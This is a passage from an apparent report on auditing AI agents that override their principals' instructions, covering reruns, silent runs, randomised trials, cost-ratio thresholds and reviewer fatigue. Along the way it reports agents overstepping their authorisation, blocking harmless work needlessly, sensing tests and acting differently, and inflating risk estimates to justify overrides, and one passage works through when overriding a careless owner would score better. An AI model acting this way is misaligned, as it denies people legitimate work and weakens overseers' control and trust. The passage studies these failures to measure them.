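In an audit of an override, $a_t$ denotes the override and $a'$ the instructed action. Suppose an agent refused to run a script that merges two customer lists. The auditor reruns the situation 20 times with each action and finds that customer records disappear in six runs when the agent runs the script and in one when it refuses. The override lowered the risk of losing records by an estimated 25 percentage points, but with so few runs the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 3 to 47 points.

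Canale and Soulis also tested something close to an override, though of another agent rather than a person. A supervising model watched a run and could replace one irreversible action, such as a refund, without knowing how the run would end. Of the 87 runs, 25 would usually have succeeded without intervention, so a needless one could do damage, and the scoring also deducted five points for each intervention. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at repairing failed runs after the fact but the weakest of five at intervening live, where it scored 14.5 points lower on the same runs. An agent's convincing account of what would have gone wrong is therefore weak evidence that its overrides help.

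To measure everything an override caused, an auditor has to restore both the transcript and the files to their state before the override, then rerun the agent. Suppose an agent overrode an instruction at step 10, and the auditor only edits the transcript at step 15 so that the agent appears to have complied. The files still reflect the override, so the agent continues from a history that doesn't match them. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) explains that editing only the history measures the direct effect of what the agent reads.

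The copy also has to behave like the original. Canale and Soulis check that every earlier action produces exactly the same result as before, which is possible because their simulated shop is deterministic. A live website or shared database won't repeat results as reliably. *Attributing Agent Failures* compares several other replay methods and finds that none reports how often a restored run agrees with a reference run. One of them, *Causal Agent Replay*, was validated only on two synthetic models.

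Even with perfect restoration, some situations turn out differently from one run to the next. Canale and Soulis kept only runs that nearly always failed or nearly always succeeded on restart, which left 103 of 143. That makes sense for a benchmark, but an auditor who dropped the unstable cases would lose many of those in which an override might have changed the outcome. It is better to keep them and run more repetitions.

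Forcing the agent to comply can also distort the measurement, because an agent that had decided to refuse may try to undo the instructed action at the next step. The compliance branch then shows what a reluctant agent would do. The auditor can check for this by having a different agent continue some of the runs.

### Simulated people and agents that notice tests

A sandbox can restore files, but it can't return the shop owner to her earlier state, so a language model usually has to play her part. Language models imitate people poorly in ways that matter here. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. Those that also rated the agent often gave it higher ratings than people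 did.

After a mistaken override, a real owner might object at once and limit the damage, or she might lose patience and stop using the agent. A simulated owner who quietly accepts the override would do neither, so the simulation could make the override look more or less harmful than it is.

The direction of the error also depends on the task. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated users understated agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on moderately difficult ones. Replacing the model that played the user changed the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. An auditor should repeat a rerun with several simulators and have real people play the principal in a sample of cases. The result is inconclusive if the estimated effect of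 the override is smaller than the differences between simulators.

The agent may also recognise the sandbox as a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews evidence that leading models can distinguish tests from real use at rates well above chance, and that models which mention being tested often behave more safely. The size of the effect is disputed. In some experiments, adding mentions of being tested to a model's written reasoning, or removing them, changed how often it acted covertly. The same kind of edit had little or no effect on the answers of openly available reasoning models.

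An agent's awareness of being tested may depend on its setup as well as on the model. In *Behavioral Assurance for Socially Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a character whose instructions made it wary of exploitation was the most vocal about being tested, calling the questions a "lightning round". This is only suggestive, because each character answered each question once, in one continuous conversation.

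An agent that suspects a test may override instructions more or less often than usual. In a rerun, this matters most when the auditor wants to know how often the agent overrides instructions. It matters less when the auditor wants to know the effect of one particular override, because the auditor fixes that action in each branch, although the agent's later behaviour could still change. As a partial check, the auditor can let the agent choose freely from the restored state. If the agent overrode the instruction in the original run but almost never does so in 50 reruns, the sandbox may not be reproducing the original conditions.

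### Running the override rule silently

In a silent run, which involves real people and real consequences, the software records each instruction the agent would have overridden but still carries it out. In the control group of the Philadelphia trial, the software likewise logged 148 alerts that clinicians never saw. For agents, the design remains a proposal based on trials like that one.

A silent run reveals $Y(0)$, the outcome that an override hides. Suppose a rule would have blocked 40 of a shop's 2,000 instructions in a month, and the staff find that 34 of the 40 did no harm. Active overrides could then have prevented at most six incidents, and would have interrupted harmless work 34 times. A silent run of Agent D would have revealed its 285 needless blocks before they stopped any work.

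The design can't show what happens when the software actually blocks someone. People may look for a workaround, miss a deadline or give up on something they needed. If the Philadelphia hospitals had only run their alert silently, they would have learned how often clinicians prescribed the two drugs together, but not that the alert could delay treatment, as it did in four cases.

It also requires the auditor to let some doubtful instructions through. That is acceptable for a possible typing error in a newsletter, but not for an instruction that would expose customers' addresses. The auditor has to exclude harmful instructions like that in advance, which leaves out the overrides that may matter most. Rerunning the excluded cases in a sandbox can provide some of the missing evidence.

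Silent runs are easiest when a separate rule, such as a check on large payments, triggers the override. When the agent itself decides whether to comply, a second copy has to read the same input and state what it would do. The copy may say it would refuse when it would in fact have complied. After the copy first disagrees with the agent, its later answers are harder to interpret because it is reading the history of a task it would have handled differently.

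### Randomising between overriding and consulting

The remaining option is to run an experiment during normal work. Whenever the agent decides to override an instruction, the software randomly either lets the override proceed or turns it into a question for the principal. The random choice is made outside the model, so the agent has no warning of it.

The difference in outcomes between the two groups is the average effect of overriding instead of asking, among cases in which the agent was about to override. It includes delays, annoyance and workarounds by real people, which a sandbox reproduces poorly and a silent run misses. It does not show what would have happened if the agent had complied. The owner's answers give some evidence about that, but she may approve an instruction she should have withdrawn.

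The principal has to agree to the experiment beforehand. Otherwise the auditor would be creating overrides that the agent had no permission to make. The stakes also have to be low enough that either choice is acceptable, so the results may not apply to emergencies, where waiting for an answer could be dangerous.

Such an experiment needs many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of bad outcomes from 10% to 5%, an auditor would need about 430 cases in each group. For a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the number rises to roughly 4,700. A single shop might never have that many cases, but a developer with thousands of willing customers could.

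An override can also change how a person gives her next instruction. If the agent overrides a shop owner on Monday, she may word Tuesday's request more carefully, which affects the results in both groups. The auditor can avoid this by assigning each owner to one group for the whole experiment, as the Philadelphia team did with clinicians. Because events involving the same owner resemble one another, the experiment then needs more cases than the figures given above.

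Before starting, the auditor should decide which outcomes to measure, including the damage that an override could do. For the newsletter agent, that means counting late mailings and lost sales as well as pricing errors. Someone who doesn't know which group is which should check both for these outcomes. The auditor should also decide in advance what would end the experiment. The Philadelphia team checked for delays every month, which allowed the ethics board to stop the trial after four delays. Weekly checks might suit an agent that handles hundreds of instructions a day.

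## Weighing unwarranted and missed overrides by cost

An auditor who has counted an agent's mistakes still has to decide which kind is worse. In the earlier comparison over the same 1,000 instructions, Agent A made 45 unwarranted overrides and missed 5 warranted ones, while Agent B made 2 unwarranted overrides and missed 10 warranted ones. Neither agent does better on both measures, so choosing between them requires a cost ratio, which is how many times worse a missed override is than an unwarranted one.

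### The threshold for overriding

Let an unwarranted override cost 1 and a missed override cost $r$, and let correct decisions cost nothing. Suppose the agent thinks an instruction is unsound with probability $p$. Overriding is a mistake only if the instruction is sound, so its expected cost is $1-p$. Complying is a mistake only if the instruction is unsound, so its expected cost is $rp$. Overriding is the better choice when

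$$1-p < rp, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{1}{1+r}.$$

The threshold is 16.7% if a missed override is 5 times as bad as an unwarranted one, and 4.8% if it is 20 times as bad. These ratios do not yet account for whether the agent has permission to override.

Suppose the shop owner's agent estimates a 10% chance that the €4 coat price in her newsletter is a typing error. If holding a correct newsletter does 1 unit of harm and sending a wrong price does 20, the expected harm is 0.9 from holding and 2 from sending, so the agent should hold the newsletter. If sending a wrong price does only 5 units of harm, the same 10% chance gives sending an expected harm of 0.5, so the agent should send it.

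Doctors use the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *Decision curve analysis revisited*, Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011) define $P$ as the profit from treating a sick patient and $L$ as the loss from treating a healthy one, so the treatment threshold is $L/(L+P)$. Setting $L$ to 1 and $P$ to $r$ gives the rule above. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, Pauker and Kassirer (1980) extended this kind of threshold to cases where the doctor can order a test first.

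When the threshold is low, an agent can be justified in overriding instructions even if most of its overrides turn out to be mistaken. Suppose a missed override costs 20 times as much as an unwarranted one, and each of 20 instructions has a 5% chance of being unsound. An agent that overrides them all will make about 19 mistakes, for a total cost of about 19. An agent that follows them all will make about one mistake, for a cost of about 20. So Agent A's record of three mistaken overrides in every four does not show that it overrides too often.

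### Net benefit and the two agents

Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, used the threshold to score diagnostic tests and prediction models. Their measure, net benefit, starts with the share of patients whom the test correctly flags and subtracts the share whom it wrongly flags, after multiplying the second share by the odds at the threshold. For an agent, those odds are $1/r$. With $b$ as the share of instructions that are unsound, $s$ as the agent's sensitivity and $f$ as the share of sound instructions that it overrides,

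$$\text{net benefit} = s\,b - \frac{f\,(1-b)}{r}.$$

Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, explain the idea with prostate cancer. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. In their invented example, 10% of the men have a dangerous cancer, and a test detects 40% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the others. At this threshold, the test's net benefit is 0.04 − 0.09/9, or 0.03. Using it is as good as finding three cancers in every 100 men with no unnecessary biopsies.

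At a ratio of 20, Agent A's net benefit is 0.01275 and Agent B's is 0.0099. Agent A's overrides are therefore as beneficial as stopping about 13 unsound instructions per 1,000 with no unwarranted overrides, and Agent B's are as beneficial as stopping about 10. At a ratio of 5, Agent B does better, with the equivalent of 9.6 stopped per 1,000 compared with 6 for Agent A.

Adding up the cost of each agent's mistakes gives the same ranking and may be easier for the agent's owner to follow. The last column shows an agent that follows every instruction.

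| Cost ratio | Threshold | Agent A | Agent B | Follows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 12 | 20 |
| 5 | 16.7% | 70 | 52 | 100 |
| 8.6 | 10.4% | 88 | 88 | 172 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 145 | 202 | 400 |
| 50 | 2.0% | 295 | 502 | 1,000 |

The two agents tie when a missed override is 8.6 times as bad as an unwarranted one, because Agent A's 43 extra unwarranted overrides are then as bad as Agent B's 5 extra missed ones. If a missed override is less than 3 times as bad, the owner would do better with an agent that never overrides instructions than with Agent A.

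An auditor should publish the whole table, or a graph of it, rather than a single total. Owners can then choose Agent B if they think a missed override is about three times as bad as an unwarranted one, or Agent A if they think it is 30 times as bad. The ratio at which the agents tie is uncertain because auditors usually estimate missed overrides from a sample. If reviewers had estimated 20 missed overrides for Agent B instead of 10, the tie would have come at a ratio of about 2.9.

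### The price of asking

The threshold assumes that the agent has to comply or override. Often it can also ask. Suppose a question to the principal costs 0.1, counting her time and the interruption, and her answer always reveals whether the instruction is sound. With a missed override at 20, asking is better than complying when 0.1 is less than $20p$, which is when $p$ is above 0.5%. It is better than overriding when 0.1 is less than $1-p$, which is when $p$ is below 90%. In general, with $c$ as the cost of a question, asking is best when

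$$\frac{c}{r} < p < 1-c.$$

Pauker and Kassirer found the same structure in medicine. The doctor should withhold treatment below a "testing" threshold, treat at once above a "test-treatment" threshold, and test in between.

An agent that can ask the principal needs much stronger evidence to justify overriding an instruction on its own. In the example with Agents A and B, 2% of instructions are unsound. If nobody can answer, an override is justified once the probability that the instruction is unsound reaches 4.8%, which takes evidence only about 2.5 times as likely to appear with an unsound instruction as with a sound one. If the principal can answer, the threshold is 90%, which takes evidence about 440 times as likely. A price that looks odd would rarely be evidence that strong.

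An agent also gains little by overriding without asking. It can save at most the 0.1 cost of the question, and only if it is certain to be right. An agent that feels 95% sure but is right half the time has an expected cost of 0.5 when it overrides, five times the cost of asking.

Asking questions also makes a suspicious agent more useful. If Agent A had asked the principal about the 60 instructions it overrode, then at a ratio of 20 the questions would have added 6 to its total and its five missed overrides 100, for a total of 106 instead of 145. At a ratio of 5, its total would have fallen from 70 to 31. Agent B's total would have fallen only from 52 to 51.2, so Agent A would be better than Agent B at a ratio of 5 as well.

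Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built this calculation into agents. Before each question, a language model estimates what the user might want, simulates possible answers and calculates how much they would be expected to improve the final decision. The agent asks only if that improvement exceeds a set penalty for asking. For a single reliable answer about whether an instruction is sound, the expected improvement is the smaller of $rp$ and $1-p$. In tests that included diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The researchers chose the penalty, so the tests do not show how much a question burdens a real person.

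One way to find that cost is to adapt a question that Vickers and colleagues asked doctors about the burden of a diagnostic test: if the test were perfect, how many patients would you test to find one true case? A shop owner could say how many questions she would answer to catch one bad instruction. If she says 200, a question costs 1/200 as much as a missed override, which is the 0.1 in the example. Her answer may depend on when the questions come. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites experiments in which the timing of an interruption affected how well people did their work.

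Zhang and colleagues report that agents in AuthorizationBench consulted the simulated principal before finishing in 31.8% of runs. Claude Sonnet 5 did so most often, in 45.6% of its runs, and Gemini 3.8 Flash least often, in 8.3%. Agents that consulted exceeded their authorisation 7.6 percentage points less often, though this may be partly because careful agents ask more. If consulting caused the whole difference, asking in about 13 runs would prevent one overstep. With a penalty of 0.1 for each question, asking would then be worthwhile if the penalty for an overstep were more than 1.3.

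### Slow, absent or careless principals

Delay raises the cost of asking. If the owner will not answer for several hours and the wait raises that cost to 0.5, asking is best only at probabilities between 2.5% and 50%. Once the cost passes about 0.95, asking is never best, and the agent should again use the single threshold of 4.8%. It should also use that threshold if the harm will occur before anyone can reply. If the agent can safely wait for an answer, the owner being asleep does not justify an override.

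Careless answers matter more than the cost of asking might suggest. Suppose the owner replies at once but is wrong 5% of the time, and the agent does whatever she says. Some of her mistakes let an unsound instruction through, at a cost of 20. Asking is then best when the probability that the instruction is unsound is between about 0.8% and 44%. Above that range the calculation favours overriding her, even where the agent is more likely to be wrong than right. This uncomfortable result depends on the calculation giving no value to her being the one who decides.

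A question is also wasted if the human will not look into it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models human oversight with a penalty for asking. It shows that an AI that has seen a problem should ask only if the human already thinks a problem is likely enough to be worth checking, because otherwise she will not step in.

### Where medicine gets its weights

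Hospitals often grade harm on a severity scale. For example, analysts for the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory gathered 5,399 medication-error reports from 2005 to 2014 that involved overrides, each with a harm score adapted from a national scale. A scale like this ranks a death above a temporary injury, but it doesn't specify how many temporary injuries are as bad as a death. Someone has to choose those numbers before an auditor can add up the harm.

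One way to weigh overrides is by how much money they cost. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2018), in *The national cost of adverse drug events*, estimated what inappropriate overrides of medication alerts cost US hospitals in a year. They started with 40,990 adult inpatients at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, who had about 1.64 million medication orders, and scaled these figures up to the 29.7 million adult hospital stays in the US in 2014. Using rates from earlier research, their basic model gave 78.8 million alerts, 5.5 million inappropriate overrides and about 196,600 adverse drug events. Treating the preventable events would cost between $871 million and $1.8 billion.

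These totals imply about 3.6 adverse events per 100 inappropriate overrides and roughly $160 to $330 in treatment costs per inappropriate override. Slight and colleagues also estimated that clinicians and pharmacists spent 175,000 hours answering the alerts, time worth $16.9 million. That is about eight seconds and 21 cents per alert, so one inappropriate override costs as much as answering roughly 700 to 1,500 alerts.

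That figure is not a valid cost ratio because the estimate covers only one of the two errors. The estimate includes the harm when a doctor dismisses a good alert and the time spent reading alerts, but not the harm when a doctor obeys a bad alert and a patient goes without a drug. It therefore leaves out harms like the four delayed treatments in the Philadelphia hard-stop trial.

The national total also depends on how closely one hospital resembles the rest, and it uses an average rate of harm even though rates differ widely between types of alert. Poly and colleagues report that in intensive care, inappropriate overrides were followed by 11.1 adverse events per 100 for age-related alerts and 30.8 for kidney alerts. A separate study of dose alerts found 5.0 per 100. Applying that rate to all 5.5 million inappropriate overrides would give 275,000 events. The intensive care average of 16.5 would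 give more than 900,000, although patients in intensive care are much sicker than most. Some events would also have occurred anyway, since adverse events followed appropriate overrides too.

Slight and colleagues call their cost range cautious because it leaves out lawsuits and the cost of the injuries to the patients themselves. That may be acceptable for a hospital's budget, but leaving out the cost to patients makes the range an incomplete measure of how bad the overrides were.

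### Who sets the weights

McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) pointed out that the right cutoff for a medical test depends on whether the doctor is concerned with harm to health or financial cost. Patients' concerns also differ. In the prostate example, a man with young children may fear a missed cancer most, while another may dread the biopsy.

The people affected by an agent may also weigh its mistakes differently. The shop owner may regard a delayed newsletter as a serious loss and a leaked address as an embarrassment. Her customers, who don't care when the newsletter arrives, would give the leak much more weight relative to the delay. If she alone sets the weights, the audit will measure how well the agent protects her, even though its mistakes may harm others instead.

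A developer could choose whichever ratio makes its agent look best. For Agents A and B, moving the ratio from 8 to 9 changes the winner. The auditor should therefore consult the principal and representatives of other people the agent could harm, then set a range of ratios before seeing the results. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (2016) accepts that exchange rates are subjective and suggests plotting net benefit over a range of reasonable ones. Vickers and colleagues stopped their graph at a threshold of 20% because they thought no one could reasonably demand a higher risk before accepting a biopsy.

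Agreeing on a range of ratios may not settle which agent is better. If the people consulted accept any ratio from 15 to 50, Agent A is better throughout. If they accept any ratio from 5 to 15, the choice depends on whose view counts, and the auditor should report that instead of picking a number in the middle.

### Rare catastrophes

An agent's average cost can look low because the worst event has not happened. Suppose one instruction in 10,000 would lead to a disaster costing 10,000, and the agent would follow it. The disaster adds 1,000 to the expected cost of every 1,000 instructions, far more than the 145 or 202 in the earlier comparison. Yet about nine out of ten audits of 1,000 instructions would contain no such instruction, so the agent's total would not include the disaster.

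To be 95% confident that the disaster rate is below one in 10,000, an auditor would need to check about 30,000 randomly chosen instructions and find no disasters. Testers also can't list all the dangerous cases in advance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that flexible agents have too many possible sequences of actions for anyone to list every failure, and that some of their errors are irreversible. The auditor should report severe cases and near misses separately from the total, and give the highest disaster rate that the sample cannot rule out.

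The simple threshold is also hard to apply when the cost ratio is very large. At a ratio of 10,000, an agent that can't ask should override on a suspicion of 0.01%, and no agent can reliably distinguish a probability that small from zero. Being able to ask removes much of this difficulty, because the upper limit for asking, $1-c$, does not depend on $r$. With a reliable answer at a cost of 0.1, the agent still needs to be 90% sure before it overrides without asking, however bad the possible disaster. Higher stakes only lower the point at which it should ask, from 0.5% at a ratio of 20 to 0.001% at a ratio of 10,000.

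### Loss of control as a cost

On a scale that counts only harm, an agent that exceeds its authorisation without hurting anyone scores zero. In AuthorizationBench, 36.6% of the oversteps, or about 480 runs, came from tasks where overstepping hurt no one. For example, an agent might react to its user's own proposed code change without permission. On 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action did direct harm, agents overstepped at similar rates, 17.9% with harm and 20.8% without. Only Gemini 3.8 Flash overstepped significantly less often when there was harm to avoid.

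One repair is to add a cost $k$ to every unauthorised override, whether or not the instruction was sound. The expected cost of overriding becomes $k + 1 - p$. If the principal gives reliable answers and $k$ is at least the cost of a question, asking is never worse than overriding. An owner who values her control at 0.1, the cost of one question, would therefore want the agent to ask however sure it is. If her answers are sometimes wrong, $k$ has to be larger, at least 1.1 for the owner who errs 5% of the time.

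When nobody can answer, the threshold for overriding becomes $(1+k)/(1+r)$. If $r$ is 20, the threshold rises from 4.8% when $k$ is 0 to 9.5% when $k$ is 1 and 28.6% when $k$ is 5. With the same $r$, the agent should never override without permission if $k$ is 20 or more.

Under this repair, a large enough benefit can still outweigh control, contrary to the view of Zhang and colleagues. An auditor who agrees with them should count unauthorised overrides separately and use cost weights only to compare mistakes the agent made within its authority. An auditor who prefers a single total should still publish both parts, because two agents can have the same total but very different numbers of unauthorised overrides.

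### Estimates that come from the agent

If the agent supplies $p$, it can get around the threshold rule by inflating its estimate. At a ratio of 20, an agent that believes there is a 2% chance the instruction is unsound should comply, but it can justify an override by reporting 5%. When the principal is available, it would have to report more than 90%, which reviewers can challenge much more easily.

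*Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' probability estimates stay the same when the costs of mistakes change. The researchers gave six small open models 200 case descriptions, such as one of a student who might drop out, and asked for the probability of the event from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they gave the models the same evidence along with the cost of each mistake, and asked for a probability and a choice of action. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models' probabilities moved by 16 to 24 percentage points beyond what random variation would explain. Between a quarter and half of their decisions also contradicted the probability they had just given.

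The measure ignores the direction of the shifts, so it does not show that models inflate $p$ to reach a decision they prefer. But shifts of that size are several times the 4.8% threshold. Training reduced them to between 2 and 12 points. The untrained models also seldom noticed when the researchers had withheld one of the costs. Deployed agents will often lack this information too, since few principals state a cost ratio.

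*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that weaker models used different thresholds for equivalent descriptions of the same decision, but the strongest models mostly did not. A consistent model can still start from a bad estimate. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), models accepted or declined contracts roughly in line with their own stated chances of success, so an overconfident estimate would lead to a bad decision. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) concludes that agents need well-calibrated starting estimates to weigh costs properly.

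To check calibration, an auditor can group instructions that the agent rated as similarly likely to be unsound and compare those probabilities with the reviewers' verdicts. Among 400 instructions that the agent rated at about 10%, reviewers should find about 40 unsound. If they find 8, the true rate is 2%, and at a ratio of 20 the agent should have followed those instructions when it could not ask. The auditor can also use Yamin and colleagues' design and ask for the probability in a new conversation that doesn't mention the costs or the possible override.

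However, checking the stated probabilities is not enough, because a model's decisions can change substantially while its probabilities barely move. In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026), models could answer or decline questions that the evidence could not settle. As the fabricated evidence became more elaborate, the share of cases in which they committed to an answer changed by 48 percentage points, while their stated probabilities moved only about 3 points further from 50%.

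The cost totals for Agents A and B avoid this problem because they use the reviewers' verdicts, not the agents' own estimates. An agent gains nothing by inflating $p$, since every sound instruction it overrides still adds 1 to its total.

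## Fatigue in those who receive overrides and those who review them

A person's answer to an agent's question may depend on how many questions came before it. A shop owner who reads the first three requests of the morning carefully may approve the thirtieth without looking. Hospitals worry about the same problem in doctors, where it is known as alert fatigue. This is a lasting decline in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by too many alerts or too many irrelevant ones.

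### Overload and desensitisation

Researchers have proposed two ways fatigue could arise. In overload, a clinician receives more information than she has time to sort, and misses important alerts among the unimportant ones. In desensitisation, she gets used to a particular alert and responds to it less as the months pass. A hospital could reduce overload by removing useless alerts, and desensitisation by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

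*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City. Over three and a half years, these clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders of recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 drug alerts. They were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. These are relative falls, so an acceptance rate of 20% would drop to 14% with one more reminder per visit.

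The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no difference, so workload as such does not seem to be the cause. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but weaker, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate could hardly fall further.

These results are consistent with overload, but the study compared clinicians with one another, so it can't show that a given clinician would accept fewer reminders if the software sent her more. Repeated reminders are also hard to interpret. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats when they had overridden the first reminder, and 51.9% when they had accepted it. A tired clinician might dismiss a repeat without reading it, but so might one who had already made up her mind about that patient.

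Ancker and colleagues tested for desensitisation by following six newly introduced reminders, expecting acceptance to peak early and then decline. Only a flu vaccination reminder for older patients showed this pattern, probably because patients who came late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. Six reminders are too few to rule desensitisation out, and Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

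### Why a high override rate is not proof

An override rate can fall without anyone paying more attention to alerts, though hospitals often treat a high rate as a sign of fatigue and a falling rate as a sign that they have cured it. After one hospital retired irrelevant interaction alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. Removing the alerts could produce that drop by itself. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts, the hospital removes 50 of those 93, and the pharmacists respond to the rest as before, they will override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

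In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) searched 22 systematic reviews of research on alerts for a better measure of fatigue. Only one review gave an operational definition of fatigue (criteria for deciding whether it is present), and that review used the number of alerts as a stand-in. Ten reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

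Ray and colleagues propose defining alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. They say that nobody has yet tested this definition. Measuring appropriate responses can reveal a decline that doesn't change the override rate. For example, a doctor receives 100 alerts a month, of which 10 are relevant. In January she overrides the 90 irrelevant alerts and accepts the 10 relevant ones. In June she again overrides 90, but 5 of those are relevant, and 5 of the 10 she accepts are irrelevant. Her override rate is still 90%, but her appropriate responses have fallen from 100 to 90.

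If she had overridden relevant alerts just as often in her first week, fatigue from this system could not explain the overrides. She might instead distrust the alerts or not understand them.

Clinicians who override every type of alert at about the same rate, however relevant it is, may have stopped telling the types apart, which is another possible sign of fatigue. In the outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, override rates differed between types, and Ray and colleagues suggest that doctors there may have underestimated drug interactions in particular. If so, the hospital should emphasise how severe the interactions are rather than cut the number of alerts, which would do less good and might remove some that patients need. But doctors in that study overrode about 78% of both allergy and kidney alerts, although overriding was usually warranted only for the allergy alerts, which is consistent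 with fatigue.

### From the agent to the people around it

Fatigue can affect the people around an AI agent that overrides instructions, including the principal who receives its refusals, warnings and requests for approval, and the reviewers who later judge its overrides. The agent itself does not tire as a clinician does.

An agent can still get worse during a long session because it may lose an early instruction, as may have happened in Summer Yue's inbox. Zhang and colleagues include this among the pressures in AuthorizationBench, with tasks in which a large volume of ordinary material can obscure or displace a detail that limits the job. The result can look like human fatigue. Suppose that early in a session, an agent asks to do something harmful in 2 of every 100 requests, and the owner stops 1 and lets 1 through. Later, 2 harmful actions per 100 requests go through. The agent may have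 lost an instruction and now propose 4, of which she still stops half, or it may still propose 2 and she no longer stops either.

An auditor who counts only completed actions can't tell these apart. The record has to contain every request and the owner's answer, including refusals. The auditor can also rerun the agent from a late point with the original instruction repeated, a test that doesn't depend on how rested or bored the owner was. If the agent's harmful requests fall back to the early rate, it had probably lost the instruction or stopped giving it enough weight.

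### How users answer requests for approval

Most of the evidence on fatigue in people comes from coding agents that ask before they run a command. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an earlier figure of 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so these rates alone don't show fatigue.

Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they do not agree to everything. They may read plans more closely than commands, but people also reject plans because they want something different, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

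Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command is more informative because the right answer was known. Testers who saw the command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, while those who saw it after 50 or more prompts caught it about 5% of the time. An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate did not change with session length.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could explain part of the difference unless the command's position was randomized. Even the fresh testers missed about 83% of the commands, so fatigue from that session could not have caused most of the failure.

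One possible cause is that people can't tell what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 of the reports, the approval request was uninformative. One example is a routine-looking command to run a setup script, which even a well-rested user would approve, although it authorises whatever code the script contains.

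Reviewers may also catch more threats when they expect them. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) reports results from a browser game in which players approve or deny an agent's commands under time pressure. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them, roughly five times the share that Anthropic's testers caught. The comparison is only suggestive, because the players knew to look for threats and the commands were different. Still, an auditor who fills a test with dangerous requests may overestimate how vigilant reviewers are on an ordinary day.

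Some people stop answering requests altogether. Eighty of the reports about agents and files involved actions that the software had approved automatically, often because the user had switched off the prompts to avoid hundreds of them per session. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and that 62% of users have used this mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands. The users most tired of prompts may therefore be missing from the approval figures, which would make fatigue look milder than it is.

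Users who switch prompts off can still supervise the agent. The Decoder reports on a separate Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. However, software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they clicked through familiar prompts and skipped review when they were short of time.

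In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites under four forms of oversight. The form of oversight had a more reliable effect on how often people were exposed to a problematic action than on whether they corrected it once it was visible. Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people's success at intervening did not improve as much. More involvement was not enough by itself, because whether people intervened depended partly on whether they recognised that a risky moment needed their judgement. A missed intervention is therefore weak evidence of fatigue if nothing on the screen showed that a decision was due.

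### Reviewers who see many changes

Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed people for longer, about seven months, in *Habituation at the Gate*. The 400 reviewers they studied repeatedly checked code changes that AI agents had proposed to open-source projects, completing 11,429 reviews in total. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the early halves of the reviewers' records to 36.8% in the late halves, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. The average number of comments on specific lines of code was 22% lower in the last tenths of the records than in the first tenths.

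In January 2025, the reviewers approved a smaller share of agents' changes than of human programmers' changes in the same projects, but by June they approved agents' changes more often, by about 10 percentage points. This reversal suggests that they did not simply become more lenient with everyone. The typical size of an agent's change stayed the same, so the work had not become easier in that respect.

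Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation. They argue that reviewers with good reason to trust the agents would have approved more changes but inspected them as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a reviewer who reads carefully and finds nothing wrong has little to write. Better code would therefore also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. All four main agents received updates during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not directly measure whether the agents' code improved. The study shows that reviewers' behaviour changed, but not whether the change was a mistake or a sensible response to better code.

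### Consulting a principal who never tires

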